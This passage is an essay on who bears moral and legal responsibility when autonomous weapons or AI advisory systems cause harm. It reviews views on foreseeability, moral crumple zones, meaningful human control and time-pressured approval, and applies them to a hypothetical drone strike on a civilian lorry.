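*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who causes a crash. By then the driver can't control the car properly, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

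Lauwaert and Oimann make the same point with a driver who has epilepsy. He knows he might have a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. They consider him responsible even though he lost control of the car, because he helped to cause the injury, knew about the risk and was able to weigh it.

These examples show that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control when it occurs. They support a weaker requirement, that she must have controlled something earlier that led to the harm. The commander meets this requirement because she approved the mission, but the operator may not if her only job was to watch a drone that someone else had decided to send.

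### How much did anyone have to foresee?

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistake even though she can't predict when or where it will happen. In their view, she has to foresee only the kind of harm, and everyone knows, or ought to know, that such weapons may kill civilians. They accept that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

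Whether the commander is responsible then depends largely on how broadly we describe the harm. "Killing a civilian" is foreseeable with almost any weapon, so a description that broad makes her answer for every error, however bizarre. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* mentions image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. If she were responsible only for errors she could foresee in that much detail, she would be responsible for hardly any. It seems fairer to ask what a careful commander would have found out before launch, such as whether the drone confuses lorries with radar vehicles and whether lorries use the valley.

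Some philosophers think careful deployment is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Susanne Burri, who argues that a conscientious commander will use autonomous weapons only where she can tell that their attacks will be permissible, and that she is responsible for the result if she uses them elsewhere. They also discuss Johannes Himmelreich, who says a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from her order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order.

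Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the commander must then be confident that the battlefield still resembles her picture of it. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. In that time, an enemy could move a radar from an empty field to the street outside a school. The commander could plead that she had no way of knowing, and the engineers that nobody can test a weapon against every situation. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a court might convict none of them. A state could still compensate the victims without proving that anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation repairs damage but does not condemn a crime.

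### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people may also blame someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the reading for another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

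Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the regulators who let standards slip. These people had at least as much influence over the accident as the operators, but they exercised it earlier and out of sight.

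Elish doesn't think operators are always blamed unfairly. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her cases show how this can happen, but they can't be used to estimate its frequency.

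A responsibility gap may make the public more likely to blame the person who was sitting at the screen. If nobody is clearly responsible and people want someone to blame, that person is the easiest to find.

### Control without intervention

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent both problems by keeping systems under meaningful human control. They set two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

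Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. We can check this by asking what the system would do if the situation were different. For example, a drone that would attack an empty vehicle tracks its commander's wish to spare children only if it would hold fire when a child climbs in.

Good test results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A bill-paying agent that had learned to recognise the layout of its owner's usual invoices could fail in the same way. It would appear to pay only what she owed, but it would also pay a forged invoice with the same layout.

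Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a drone's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the drone can do. Then nobody fully meets the condition.

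Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of harm. If the owner of the bill-paying agent understands it and has set limits that reflect her reasons, she can control it while she sleeps. An operator who approves every strike by reflex is present throughout but has no meaningful control, because her reasons do not influence what happens.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war, and it does what she wants, it is under her control, but the attack is unlawful and she is clearly to blame.

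The tracing condition is also hard to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who says that before using an autonomous weapon a general would need to know, among other things, how accurate it is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess all this without better training. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and whose reasons count when people disagree.

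### Matching responsibility to ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a condition that protects people from unfair blame. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

Ability includes the necessary skill, information, tools and time. A driver may have final authority over an automated car, but if the car warns her only at the last second, she lacks the ability to use it. Blaming her for the crash would break the rule. So would blaming a manager for an AI system's hiring decisions if she had the authority to overrule them but no means of assessing the candidates.

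When the drone's link fails, the operator can no longer stop it, and her responsibility for later attacks should drop accordingly. If an army wants someone to answer for the rest of the mission, it has to give that person real power beforehand, including the power to shorten the mission or refuse it.

The inequality alone would let an organisation give nobody any ability or responsibility, which would leave a gap. The tracing condition rules this out by requiring at least one person to understand the system well enough to answer for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues go further and want explicit links, which an investigator can inspect, between what the system does and the human decisions behind it. An advance control directive like the one Devitt proposes could record some of these links.

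### The case for a human judgement each time

Others argue that some decisions need a person's judgement in the particular case, however well people have prepared. Peter Asaro, for example, thinks a human has to decide to begin each individual attack, close to the time it happens. In a passage Devitt quotes, Asaro adds that this person needs training, information and enough time to deliberate.

One argument for this view concerns respect for the person who dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who says that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has chosen to kill that particular person. Sparrow finds this deeply disrespectful, because even in war people should acknowledge one another as persons. If he is right, neither better sensors nor a commander willing to take the blame would solve the problem.

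Burri replies that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces killing to checking whether a target is legitimate. A machine that only checks legitimacy can't decide, as a soldier can, to spare someone it may lawfully shoot.

The comparison with a lion is weak because nobody sends a lion to attack. The argument from respect also has difficulties. Artillery crews often kill people they never see, and their commander decides to shell a position without considering each person in it. Either much of ordinary warfare is disrespectful in the same way, or a commander's decision about a place and a time can sometimes be enough to show respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also suggested that future machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, although he warned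 that the technical problems were daunting. If he turns out to be right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a middle course between banning all autonomy in weapons and letting human control end at the planning stage. They want people to catch a weapon's failures, to be answerable under criminal law and to make the moral decision to kill. They would require a high level of human control unless states agree that less is enough for particular weapons and uses. Systems that shoot down incoming shells are obvious candidates for such an exception. Control at the planning stage may be enough when a weapon attacks a fixed target that people have already identified, but not when it looks for new targets.

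### When a person decides in name only

Requiring a human decision each time achieves little if the person has no time to make one. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends the idea of meaningful human control to systems that only give advice. A person can formally reject any recommendation, but under time pressure she may approve whatever the system produces.

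Sometimes the shortage of time is unavoidable. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some officials hope that AI could detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues object that even a very accurate system could occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, so people would have to check its warnings. If the system detected a launch three minutes sooner but the check took five minutes, leaders would have two minutes less to decide than they do without it.

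In other cases, commanders create the shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports, based on anonymous sources, about AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to find targets in Gaza. One source said the number of targets produced had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they generated. Another said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by one of the systems, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That system was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases.

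If these reports are accurate, time was short because of how the military organised the work. Reviewing 100 targets for half an hour each would take 50 hours, which seven people could do in an ordinary working day. The foresight premise doesn't excuse the commanders either. Nobody could say which approvals were wrong, but anyone who knew the error rate could expect about ten mistakes in every 100. Amoroso and colleagues argue that accepting such a rate means accepting that attacks on people who are not lawful targets are virtually certain.

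The officers who gave the approvals also had little reason to object. An officer who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. This adds to people's existing automation bias. Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. Training will probably achieve little while superiors still reward speed.

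### Who answers for the lorry?

The table applies these views to the drone mission. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which the link held and the operator approved the strike.

| View | Commander | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauwaert and Oimann | Must learn what kinds of harm are possible, and answers for the risk she takes | Answers only for risks she knowingly helped to create | Must think about possible harm in advance |
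| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Must understand the drone's limits and accept that others may blame her for what it does | Must check beforehand that the system lets her do her duty | Must make that check possible, and build a drone that responds to the right facts |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Needs real power to limit or refuse the mission | Answers for the ten minutes in which she could act | Must give people enough time and information to use their authority |
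| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Should not leave the choice of new targets to the drone where civilians may appear | Should judge each target | Should make the drone hold fire without that judgement |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Must give the operator time and not reward speed | Must question the recommendation | Must show the evidence clearly and slow the decision down |

The commander is most responsible if she knew that the enemy used jammers. By approving a two-hour mission, she then accepted that the drone might spend nearly all of it unsupervised. If she also knew that civilians drove through the valley, the strike was a foreseeable result of her decision. She has a better defence if she had good evidence that the road was closed and that the drone could recognise lorries.

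The operator is responsible for what she did with her ten minutes. If the drone had already labelled a lorry as a radar vehicle in the sixth minute and she ignored the error, she shares the blame. Otherwise she had no way to prevent the strike, although the press may well blame her first.

The developers are responsible if they knew that the drone confused the two kinds of vehicle and did not tell the army. Suppose instead that they described the weakness in a technical manual and expected commanders to keep the drone away from roads, but nobody trained this commander to look for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably find a responsibility gap here, because nobody both understood the weakness and felt responsible for its effects. Lauwaert and Oimann would still blame the commander, because she ought to have known. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule, blaming her is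 fair only if she had the time and training to find out. If she didn't, the blame belongs largely to the people who put her in charge without that time and training.

The hardest case is an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as one caused by an unusual combination of low sunlight and the pattern on the lorry's roof. The state can compensate the driver's family, but perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The defence that the error was unforeseeable should work only once, because if investigators find the cause and the army tells its commanders, the next commander who sends the drone out in the same light can foresee the mistake.
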